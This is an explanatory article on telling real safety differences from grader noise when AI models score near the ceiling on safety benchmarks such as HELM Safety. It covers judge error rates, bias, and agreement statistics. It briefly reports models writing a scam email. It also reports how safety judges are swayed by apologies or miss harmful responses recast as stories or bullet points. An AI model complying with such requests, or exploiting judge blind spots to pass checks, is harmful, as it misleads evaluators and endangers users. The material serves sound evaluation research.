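# Telling real safety differences from grader noise when AI models score near the ceiling

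## How a safety score is made and what happens near the ceiling

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, many of them requests for something harmful, that researchers use to test an AI model. Each prompt, together with what counts as passing it, is an item. A grader marks each response as safe or unsafe according to a set of written rules called a rubric. Some graders are people, but with dozens of models and hundreds of items, most are AI models, called judges. The tested model's safety score is the average of the verdicts on its responses.

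The method dates from a time when models failed often. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) tested models on a small set of bluntly dangerous requests, and most of them responded unsafely to more than 20% of the requests. Two years later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both scored a perfect 1.00 on that set, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). Judges still make mistakes, and a score is near the ceiling once true failures are no more common than those mistakes. At that point, a gap of a point or less between two models may come from the judge.

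### From prompt to score

HELM Safety, a benchmark suite that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched in November 2024, shows each step. The suite combines five existing datasets (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, *HELM Safety*). BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions that reveal social bias, and a program checks the answers against a key. The other four need a grader. SimpleSafetyTests is the set of blunt requests from 2023. HarmBench covers areas such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical weapons. AnthropicRedTeam reuses prompts from people who were trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour. XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon, so a model can also lose points for refusing too much.

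The datasets are small. In the current version, v1.17.0, Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* lists 100 items, its *HarmBench* lists 400, and its *Anthropic Red Team* lists 995. The launch post, by contrast, gave 38,961 attacks for AnthropicRedTeam.

One SimpleSafetyTests prompt asks for an email persuading strangers to give the writer money. HELM sends it without a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator would normally add. In the first round of tests, Llama 3 70B-Chat and GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the email while acknowledging that the request might be unethical, but refused every other request in the set. Because the set has 100 items, that one email lowered each model's score by up to one percentage point.

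Two judges, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade each response. Kaiyom and colleagues chose them partly because other candidates refused to grade some responses. They tested four judges on the HarmBench responses of DBRX-Instruct, one of the weakest models in the suite. GPT-4o graded every response, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a usable verdict on only 72.8%. Claude's refusals were concentrated among the most harmful responses, so a score based only on its usable verdicts could have made the least safe models look safer than they were.

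*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a three-point scale: 0 for a harmful response, 0.5 for an intermediate one, and 1 for a safe one. The meaning of 0.5 depends on the dataset. In HarmBench, it marks a response that neither complies nor explicitly refuses. In SimpleSafetyTests, it marks a response that is potentially, but not decisively, unsafe. HELM then averages the two judges' scores. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a five-point rubric. The two accounts would be consistent if the five points are the possible averages of two such judges' scores (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1).

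HELM averages the item scores within each dataset, then averages the results across the five datasets, so its headline score uses no pass/fail cutoff. Stewart and colleagues needed a cutoff for their statistical audit of HarmBench, and they counted only a unanimous 1.0 as a pass.

Near the ceiling, the choice of pass threshold matters a good deal. Suppose both judges give 96 of 100 responses a 1, and on the other four one judge gives 1 and the other 0.5. The mean score is 0.99, but the strict pass rate, which counts only responses that both judges score 1, is 0.96. The shortfall from a perfect score is therefore four times as large under the strict rule. The strict rule also fails a response if either judge mistakenly marks it down. If each judge wrongly marks down 2% of safe responses, and their mistakes are independent, nearly 4% of safe responses fail.

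Under this cutoff, Stewart and colleagues found mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 on AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, with almost all 81 models passing almost every item. HarmBench had a mean pass rate of 0.67 and was the only one of the four tests with enough variation left to study item by item. Kaiyom and colleagues warned of saturation, the loss of a test's ability to tell models apart, when they launched the suite.

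Whether scores reach the ceiling depends as much on the prompts as on the models. The original HarmBench wraps its requests in 16 attack methods, whereas HELM sends them directly. Kaiyom and colleagues also tested nine models with adversarial text added to the prompts, and scores fell by 25.9% on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 0.981 to 0.879.

### Failures, flags and two kinds of error

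Stewart and colleagues point out that a failed item in HELM's data is one the judges marked as a failure, and the judges may be wrong.

A failure is a response that breaks the rubric, such as the scam email, regardless of how a grader scores it. The failure rate is the share of responses that are failures. A flag is a grader's verdict that a response is a failure. Flags can be wrong; for example, a grader might flag a polite refusal because it repeats the dangerous wording of the request.

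Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses and 50 of them are failures. A judge that flags 45 of those 50 has a detection rate of 90%. If it also flags 19 of the 950 safe responses, its false-alarm rate is 2%.

Grader noise is random variation in the verdicts on the same response. For example, a judge might flag a refusal on one run and pass it on the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same responses 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in the scores came from the judges' own randomness. These scores rated general quality on a finer scale than safe or unsafe, so the figure may not apply to safety verdicts.

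Repeated grading does not average out a grader's bias, because the error is systematic. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, GPT-4o-mini as judge scored the outputs of GPT-family models 7.9 points higher than the alternative judges did on average. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that a constant bias cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. If the bias differs between the models, that difference remains in the measured gap between their scores.

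*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much safety scores change with the wording of a judge's instructions. Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the responses under 12 differently worded instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording, while GPT-4.1's ranged from 3.2% to 5.2%. The gap between these two models was about 10 points under one wording and 32 under another, even though the responses were the same. MiniMax M2, the safest of the six, ranged from 0.0% to 4.2%, a wide spread for a model so close to the ceiling. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which wording is right.

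### What a gap between two models contains

When two models' scores differ, the gap is a sum:

observed gap = true difference + choice of items + chance in the outputs + grader noise + difference in grader bias

The true difference is the gap we would measure if a perfect grader marked unlimited responses to every prompt of the relevant kind. The other four terms are error, and each can make the measured gap larger or smaller.

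The position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors through three stages of safety testing: the datasets, the algorithms that attack the models, and the evaluation of the responses.

The first stage introduces error because sets of harmful prompts are small, commonly 100 to 500 items and as few as 40 in some studies. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, because another 150 prompts of the same kind could easily have given a different result. Two models tested on the same prompts share some of this sampling error, but they have different weaknesses, and the dataset may happen to hit more of one model's than the other's.

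Because of the second stage, the calculation also requires both models to have run under the same set-up. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while varying details such as the chat template and numerical precision. Among the reasonable configurations that kept a system prompt, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Scores from two laboratories can therefore differ partly because their set-ups differ.

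At the third stage, Beyer and colleagues criticise the routine use of greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next word. The same prompt then gives the same response each time, so testing one response per item hides the uncertainty in the model's outputs. Users mostly use models that sample their words with some randomness, so a model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still produce harmful text a fair share of the time in ordinary use.

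Their sharpest example concerns bias in the automated judge. OpenAI researchers had compared the company's o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts. The automated judge gave o1 about 87.5% and Claude 78.9% (Beyer and colleagues read these values off a chart). Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about four times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.004). The OpenAI researchers had also published human verdicts of 92% for o1 and 90% for Claude, a gap well within chance (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge scored both models lower than the humans did, o1 by 4.5 points and Claude by 11.1. If the human labels are right, this difference in grader bias accounts for 6.6 points of o1's apparent 8.6-point lead.

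More prompts would have shrunk the p-value without removing the 6.6 points, so a mistaken conclusion would have looked firmer. The table shows which kinds of extra data reduce which errors.

| Source of error | More items | More responses per item | More runs of the same judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | shrinks | stays | stays |
| Chance in the outputs | shrinks | shrinks | stays |
| Grader noise between runs | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks |
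| Difference in grader bias | stays | stays | stays |

Re-running the judge on the same responses is often less useful than collecting new responses or using another judge. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which is not about safety, generating new responses produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variation as re-judging the same ones. Switching judges matters even more. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the variance between judges is about 13 times the variance between two runs of one judge.

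Disagreement between judges looks like noise across many judges, but it acts like bias in a benchmark that uses only one, because a strict judge is strict on every item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) includes a term for judge disagreement in the error of a score, and that term shrinks with more judges but not with more items. In safety ratings of four models' responses, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance to the choice of judge. Averaging over judges divides this variance by the number of judges, so HELM's two judges halve it. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the judges share, and finding those requires checking against human labels.

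Beyer and colleagues also defend the use of small datasets. They argue that small datasets cost little, let researchers try ideas quickly, and are good enough when the effect is large, and that machine learning has advanced before on flawed metrics. These arguments are reasonable for an attack that breaks most models or a defence that stops most attacks. They offer little support for using small datasets to compare two models that both pass 99% of the items, because any remaining difference must be small.

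### Why a good grader stops being good enough

A judge's false-alarm rate applies to safe responses, and its detection rate applies to failures. The number of each depends on the model under test.

At a 30% failure rate, there are many real failures to catch, so most of the judge's flags are correct even though it misses some failures and wrongly flags a few safe responses. These errors make the score somewhat inaccurate, but it can still be used to compare models because a model that fails noticeably more often will get noticeably more flags.

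When the same judge scores a model that fails 0.5% of the time, there are few real failures left to flag, but the judge still wrongly flags the same small share of safe responses. Most flags are now mistakes, so the score mainly measures how often the judge misreads this particular model's safe responses. If a second model's style causes slightly more false alarms, say because it explains its refusals at length, that model will look less safe even if it fails less often. In a set of 100 items, a 0.5% failure rate means half a failure on average, so a single false alarm adds twice as much to the failure count as the real failures do.

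## How grading errors distort low failure rates

Some of a judge's flags are failures it has caught, and the rest are safe responses it has misread. Write p for a model's failure rate, D for the judge's detection rate and F for its false-alarm rate. The share of responses that the judge flags is

flagged rate = p × D + (1 − p) × F

Suppose a model fails 0.5% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 2% of safe responses. Of 10,000 responses, 50 are failures, and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags 199 of the 9,950 safe responses. The flagged rate is therefore 2.44%, almost five times the true failure rate, and only 45 of the 244 flagged responses (18%) are failures.

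Rearranging the formula gives

flagged rate = F + (D − F) × p

This judge flags 90% of true failures (D) and 2% of safe responses (F), so D − F, known as Youden's J, is 0.88. A model that never fails still has a flagged rate of 2%, and each percentage point of true failures raises that rate by 0.88 points. Correct flags outnumber false ones only when the true failure rate is above 2.2%.

The same judge can overstate failures on one test and understate them on another. With these error rates, the flagged rate is too high for any model that fails less than 16.7% of the time. Above that threshold, missed failures outnumber false alarms, so the flagged rate is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same pattern for accuracy scores, where raw verdicts overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones.

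A conclusion about a judge's errors on a validation sample may not hold on a benchmark with a different failure rate. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 200 responses with labels from two of its authors, who judged 112 of the responses unsafe. GPT-4o-mini missed 13 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged one safe response, so the paper describes its harmful-response rates as mild underestimates. That is correct for a sample in which 56% of the responses are unsafe, but a judge with the same error rates would overstate any failure rate below about 9%.

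*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) provides a real case with few failures and human labels throughout. Annotators checked 1,250 responses from two OpenAI models for four categories of harm, for 5,000 decisions in total, and found harm in 146 of them (2.9%). A GPT-5 grader caught 70 of the 146 and raised 233 false alarms. It flagged 6.1% of the decisions, about twice the true rate, and only 23% of its flags were correct. Its accuracy was 93.4%, lower than the 97.1% that a grader would have scored by passing everything.

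Published error rates can also mislead if they use the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a "false positive rate" of 3.7% for its judge on 270 human-labelled responses, which is 10 false alarms divided by all 270 responses. The formula instead uses the share of safe responses that were wrongly flagged. The paper's other figures imply that only about 76 responses were safe, so that share was about 13%. Using 3.7% in the formula would underestimate the false alarms on a near-ceiling model by a factor of more than three.

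### How errors change the gap between two models

If the judge has the same error rates for both models, subtracting one flagged rate from the other cancels F and leaves the true gap multiplied by J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives this result. In the example, true failure rates of 0.5% and 1.0% appear as flagged rates of 2.44% and 2.88%, so a gap of 0.5 percentage points becomes 0.44.

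Grading errors shrink the gap between the two models by only 12%, but they make it much harder to detect. One model fails twice as often as the other but receives only 18% more flags, and the false alarms add chance variation to both scores. If the verdicts on the two models are independent, a tester needs about 4.5 times as many responses to detect this gap as with a perfect grader.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with the highest J, or equivalently the highest balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2. In one example, Judge A detects 76% of violations and wrongly flags about 15% of safe responses, while Judge B detects 57% and wrongly flags about 8%. B has the higher ordinary accuracy, but they prefer A because its J is higher (0.61 against 0.49).

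That advice needs qualifying near the ceiling, where almost all the chance variation in scores comes from false alarms, because B produces about half as many of these as A. For two models with failure rates around 1%, the expected gap between their scores is slightly larger relative to its random error under B than under A. A becomes the better choice when failure rates reach about 10%. When Collot and colleagues tested their advice in a simulation, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best of three judges 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. But they drew the models' failure rates evenly from 1% to 50%, so few of the simulated models were near the ceiling.

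Grading errors distort a comparison more when their rates differ between models. Suppose two models both fail 0.5% of the time and the judge detects 90% of either model's failures, but it wrongly flags 2% of one model's safe responses and 3% of the other's. The judge would then flag 2.4% of the first model's responses and 3.4% of the second's, a gap of about one percentage point between two equally safe models.

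How far apart must the false-alarm rates be to produce a given gap? For two equally safe models with the same detection rate, the formula gives

measured gap = (1 − p) × difference in false-alarm rates

so the break-even difference is the measured gap divided by (1 − p). At a failure rate of 0.5%, a difference of 1.005 points is enough to produce a one-point gap. Near the ceiling, in other words, differences in false alarms pass into the scores at almost full size.

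It takes even less to hide a real gap. The two flagged rates are equal when the judge's false-alarm rate is higher for the safer model by

J × true gap ÷ (1 − p of the safer model)

where J is the judge's value for the less safe model. For failure rates of 0.5% and 1.0%, this comes to 0.44 points. If the judge wrongly flags 2.44% of the safer model's safe responses and 2% of the other's, the models tie, although one fails twice as often. That is between four and five extra false alarms per 1,000 responses. Any more, and the order reverses.

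Validation samples are rarely large enough to rule out such a difference. The single false alarm among 88 safe responses in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 6.2%.

Detection rates matter much less here because there are few failures to detect. If two models both fail 0.5% of the time, and the judge detects 90% of one model's failures but 70% of the other's, their flagged rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

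*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives the general formula for two models that may differ in their true failure rate (p), the share of failures the grader detects (D), and the grader's false-alarm rate (F). The bias in one model's measured failure rate is (1 − p) × F − p × (1 − D), or false alarms minus missed failures. The error in the measured gap between the models is the difference between their biases. The algebra comes from epidemiology, where a medical test may work better in one group of patients than in another.

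Crayton studied differences between prompts. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. The scorer looked reliable overall, with an F1 score of 0.916 (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct). But its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. The lowest and highest rates come from only one response out of 38 and seven out of 21, and a test did not rule out chance as the reason for the variation.

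A comparison on matched cases is more convincing. The automatic scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims when a follow-up message expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when it neutrally asked the model to reconsider. A separate AI rater scored the same responses and found a difference of only 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The automatic scorer's gap was 7.0 points larger (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8). This shows that the gap depends on the grader, but without human labels to check against, it doesn't show which grader was right.

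Changing the judge can also change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a published test of an attack on two Claude models. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. In Zhang's experiment with 12 wordings of a judge's instructions, the two safest models, GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2, changed places between wordings in 51.5% of random resamples of the requests. DeepSeek V3 almost always stayed last because it was much less safe than the others.

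### Why a judge misreads some models more often than others

When responding safely, one model refuses in a single sentence, another apologises first, and a third explains at length why the request is dangerous and what to do instead. Hu and colleagues had AI models classify all 329 of the GPT-5 grader's errors on responses. In 47% of them the response had an educational or explanatory framing, and in 44% the grader reacted to harmful-sounding words. A model that tends to give explanations therefore gives such a grader more chances to raise a false alarm.

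Models differ greatly in how often their safe responses contain refusal phrases. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 9,415 risky Chinese queries and checked the responses against a list of such phrases. About 60% of the safe responses from Qwen3.5-397B contained one, compared with about 15% of those from DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that treats refusal phrases as evidence of safety would therefore have far less evidence to use when grading DeepSeek.

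Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested directly whether judges react to such surface features. They collected 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, toxicity, sexually explicit content and self-harm. Three people labelled each pair. Eleven judges from five model families then decided which response in a pair was safer, or whether the two were equally safe. The researchers varied five features:

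- an apology at the start
- a fake citation of an authoritative source
- a closing offer of further help
- a longer wording with the same meaning
- the order in which the judge saw the two responses

In one test, each judge compared a response with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. When the alteration was an added apology, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the altered copy over the original by 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o preferred it by 83, although the apology didn't make a harmful response any less harmful. Command R preferred the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus showed almost no preference, favoring the original by 2.

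The other test is closer to real use. Each judge compared responses from two different models, and the researchers altered all the responses from one of them. Adding an apology raised that model's win rate by up to 15 points, and it shifted the win rate by more than 2 points, up or down, for nine of the eleven judges. Response order had a larger effect, with shifts of up to 29 points. Fake citations lowered the win rate by up to 8 points. Extra length and closing offers changed it by no more than about 2 points, so this test gives little support to the common belief that judges reward long answers.

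The larger model in each family agreed with the human labels more often, but these features could still sway a judge with high agreement. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, did better than most individual judges, but apologies and order still affected its verdicts.

These effect sizes are not false-alarm rates, because the judges were choosing between two responses. Most safety benchmarks grade one response at a time, so order plays no role. Differences also tend to look larger when a judge is forced to choose between near-identical texts, and these judges date from 2024. Two findings still apply: a polite phrase can move a verdict, and judges differ in which way it moves. Since the break-even difference is 0.44 points, a small fraction of a 15-point effect would be enough to hide a real gap.

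Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how style affects judges that grade one response at a time. They had an AI model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. People who labelled the rewritten versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, so the rewriting had not changed how harmful the responses were. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories.

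Near the ceiling, the paper's smaller change in false alarms matters more than its headline result, the rise in missed failures. Across judges and styles, false-alarm rates changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a 24-point rise in the miss rate lowers the flagged rate by 0.12 points, while a 6-point rise in the false-alarm rate raises it by about 6. The sample had only 50 safe responses, so the 6-point rise comes from three of them, and the experiment gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

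A judge's error rates can also differ between two models because the models succeed on different items. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) separates this effect from differences in how the judge treats the models. Even if the judge grades each task the same way for both models, its overall error rates can differ because one model solves more of the tasks that the judge tends to misgrade. When both models pass 99% of the same set of items, though, their safe responses cover nearly the same items. A sizeable difference in false alarms must then come from how the models write, unless the judge almost always misgrades the few items on which they differ.

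In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured J separately for two models on non-safety tasks. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For mathematics questions, the difference could have been due to chance. Assuming equal error rates is therefore sometimes reasonable, but a tester needs labelled responses from each model to know when. Correction formulas that apply the grader's error rates on one model to another have the same problem.

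### How large the error rates are

Yang and colleagues tested seven specialised safety judges on their Chinese benchmark. They wrote 538 plain queries based on an internal safety policy and disguised them in 21 ways to make 8,877 more. The table gives the judges' error rates on responses to the disguised queries. The last two columns show the formula's results for a hypothetical model that fails 1% of the time.

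| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Youden's J | Flagged rate at 1% failures | Share of those flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 0.51 | 12.9% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 0.45 | 15.4% | 3.9% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 0.39 | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 0.39 | 7.2% | 6.3% |
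| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 0.35 | 8.5% | 5.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 0.20 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 0.20 | 3.3% | 6.9% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | −0.25 | 68.6% | 0.6% |

None of these judges comes close to the 90% and 2% of the worked example. YuFeng-XGuard has the highest J, but WildGuard raises so few false alarms that a larger share of its flags would be correct. PolyGuard's negative J means it flags a larger share of safe responses than of unsafe ones, so a model that failed more often would receive fewer flags.

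The rates also depend on the kind of query. The median false-alarm rate across the seven judges was 41.9% when queries were disguised in one particular way. On plain queries, most judges disagreed with the reference labels much less often, so the last two columns probably exaggerate the problem for an ordinary near-ceiling test. The judges are small classifiers, and general-purpose frontier models may do better.

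On the 538 plain queries, the failure rates according to the reference labels were 0.93% for Qwen3.5, 1.12% for MiniMax-M2.5, 1.86% for Kimi-K2.5 and 3.35% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen3.5 failed five times and MiniMax-M2.5 six times, so one wrong label would be enough to erase the gap between them.

AI models helped produce the reference labels. Three models labelled each response, a fourth reviewed their disagreements, and three experts inspected between 20% and 80% of the responses, depending on how much the models had disagreed. Where the three models agreed, the experts inspected only 20% of the responses, so they could easily have missed a mistake that all three models shared.

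*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, reports similar difficulties with English-language attacks. The chosen panel of judges missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones, which gives a J of 0.46. This was the best balance among the panels the developers tried, and they had deliberately favoured catching hazards over avoiding false alarms. The benchmark compares each system with a fixed reference so that errors common to both partly cancel, but the developers warn that errors may differ between systems and so cancel unevenly.

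### What "A Coin Flip for Safety" found

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety judges do only slightly better than chance when models are under attack.

The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and put them to four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. They sent some requests unchanged and used automated attacks to alter others. Of the 6,642 human labels, the researchers produced 2,370 themselves and paid outside labellers for the other 4,272. Each label is a score from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counts as harmful. The labellers judged whether the model had complied, not whether its instructions would work. When the researchers checked 90 of the outside labels, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

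They then compared four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) with the human labels on 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack. Guessing would be 50% accurate, and the judges averaged 57% according to the text or 53% according to a figure caption. On Llama's responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier reached only 45%. Moving the threshold between safe and unsafe did not help. JailJudge scored a harmful Llama response above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

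These figures do not describe the judges' accuracy on ordinary output, because people labelled only the responses that another judge, based on StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This avoided the expense of labelling every response, most of which were obvious refusals, but it excluded those refusals, which judges grade correctly.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 safe responses and the first judge wrongly flags 200 of them. A second judge wrongly flags 100 of those 200 and none of the others. The second judge's false-alarm rate is only 1% overall, but it is wrong on half of the 200 responses that people see. Near-chance accuracy on filtered responses is therefore compatible with a low overall false-alarm rate, so the study's accuracy figures should not be used in the flagged-rate formula. The filter also removed every failure that the first judge missed, so the study provides no evidence about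 those failures.

The study does provide strong evidence about flags. Of the 6,642 flagged responses, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 21.6% of the first judge's flags were real. (The paper's text swaps the two percentages.) That is close to the 18% in the worked example, but here the reason is that the attacks produced many strange responses. The four other judges could barely tell the real flags from the false ones. A near-ceiling model's reported failures are a short list of flags, and this result suggests that a second judge of this kind is a poor substitute for having people read the list.

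Agreement among judges did not solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues scored each response by how close the four judges came to a unanimous verdict, and compared the average for each request with the judges' accuracy on it. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. The researchers also looked at responses on which all the other judges had erred, and found that the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. The judges share blind spots, so a majority vote can't remove them. (Agreement statistics have further problems of their own when almost everything passes.)

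False alarms also build up when a test allows many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses and a single flag counts the item as failed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% across ten independent safe responses and 87% across 100. Schwinn and colleagues found this inflation in an attack that generates many responses and keeps the one that looks most harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that were real.

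The researchers offer two datasets as a partial remedy. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers chose the requests and measured the improvement using the same labels. Even 70% accuracy on balanced data gives a J of only 0.4. JudgeStressTest collects 971 responses that at most one of the four judges graded correctly, so that developers can test new judges on difficult cases.

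## Measuring agreement between graders when almost everything passes

One way to check a judge is to have a second grader mark the same responses and see how often their verdicts match. This is cheap because it needs no answer key, but two graders can agree and both be wrong. Papers usually report agreement as a single coefficient. When almost every response passes, the same two graders can get an excellent or a mediocre score depending on the coefficient.

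### One table, five results

Suppose two graders mark the same 1,000 responses. Each flags 10, and they have 5 flags in common.

| | Grader B flags | Grader B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Grader A passes | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of responses on which the verdicts match, which here is (5 + 985) ÷ 1,000, or 99%. It doesn't correct for matches that happen by chance. Two graders that each flagged 10 responses at random would still match on about 98%.

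Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, subtracts the matches that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if each grader kept its own flagging rate but placed its flags at random. If A flags a share a of the responses and B flags a share b, chance agreement is a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b). In the example, that is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802, so kappa is 0.0098 ÷ 0.0198 = 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

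Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is how often two verdicts drawn at random from the pool of all the graders' verdicts would differ. Of the 2,000 verdicts in the pool, 20 are flags, so the expected disagreement is 1.98%. The observed disagreement is 1%, so alpha is 0.495, almost the same as kappa.

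Alpha also works with more than two graders and with scores on a scale, but a single coefficient can hide that one grader agrees less with the others. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.63 for three AI judges that scored test conversations for harmful compliance. Two of the judges ranked the conversations almost alike, with a correlation of 0.90, while the third judge's correlations with them were 0.65 and 0.60.

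Kilem Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the average of the two graders' flag rates. In the example, the chance term is only 0.0198, so AC1 is 0.9702 ÷ 0.9802 = 0.99.

Agreement on flags excludes responses that both graders passed. It is twice the number of shared flags divided by the two graders' total number of flags. If each grader flags 10 responses and 5 of those are shared, agreement is 2 × 5 ÷ (10 + 10) = 50%. This means that if one grader flags a response, there is a 50% chance that the other flagged it too.

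The last column of the next table shows what happens to each measure if the graders still flag 10 responses each but never flag the same one.

| Measure | What it takes as chance agreement | 5 shared flags | No shared flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Nothing | 99% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | Each grader flags at random, at its own rate | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Verdicts come at random from one common pool | 0.50 | −0.01 |
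| Gwet's AC1 | Graders toss a coin on the few responses they can't decide | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Agreement on flags | Nothing | 50% | 0% |

### The kappa paradox

Graders can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa, which Feinstein and Cicchetti described as a paradox in 1990. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates this with two sets of 100 cases, where the graders agree on 85 cases in each set. Kappa is 0.70 in the set where yes and no are about equally common, but 0.32 in the set where both graders mostly say yes.

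A second paradox is that kappa can be higher when raters differ more in strictness. With agreement fixed at 60%, kappa was 0.13 for two raters who said yes to 60% and 70% of cases, and 0.26 for two who said yes to 60% and 30%. So a higher kappa does not always mean that raters share a standard.

The first paradox looks less strange after a little algebra. When two graders flag equally often,

kappa = (agreement on flags − flagged rate) ÷ (1 − flagged rate)

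When graders flag 1% of responses, the two small corrections hardly matter, and kappa nearly equals agreement on flags. Percent agreement is high because of the 985 responses that neither grader flagged. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox tends to appear once one of the two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases. In a safety test near the ceiling, passes may make up 99%.

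If neither grader flags anything, chance agreement is 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero. *RefusalBench* (2025), which used four AI models to check its test items, lists one model's kappas on one dataset as not applicable because that model approved almost everything.

### The dispute over AC1

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) starts with a table of 125 people whom two raters sorted into "plus" and "minus". Both raters chose plus for 118 people and disagreed about the other seven. They agreed on 94.4% of people, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this result absurd and attributes it to the term for chance agreement, which is calculated as if any verdict could be a guess.

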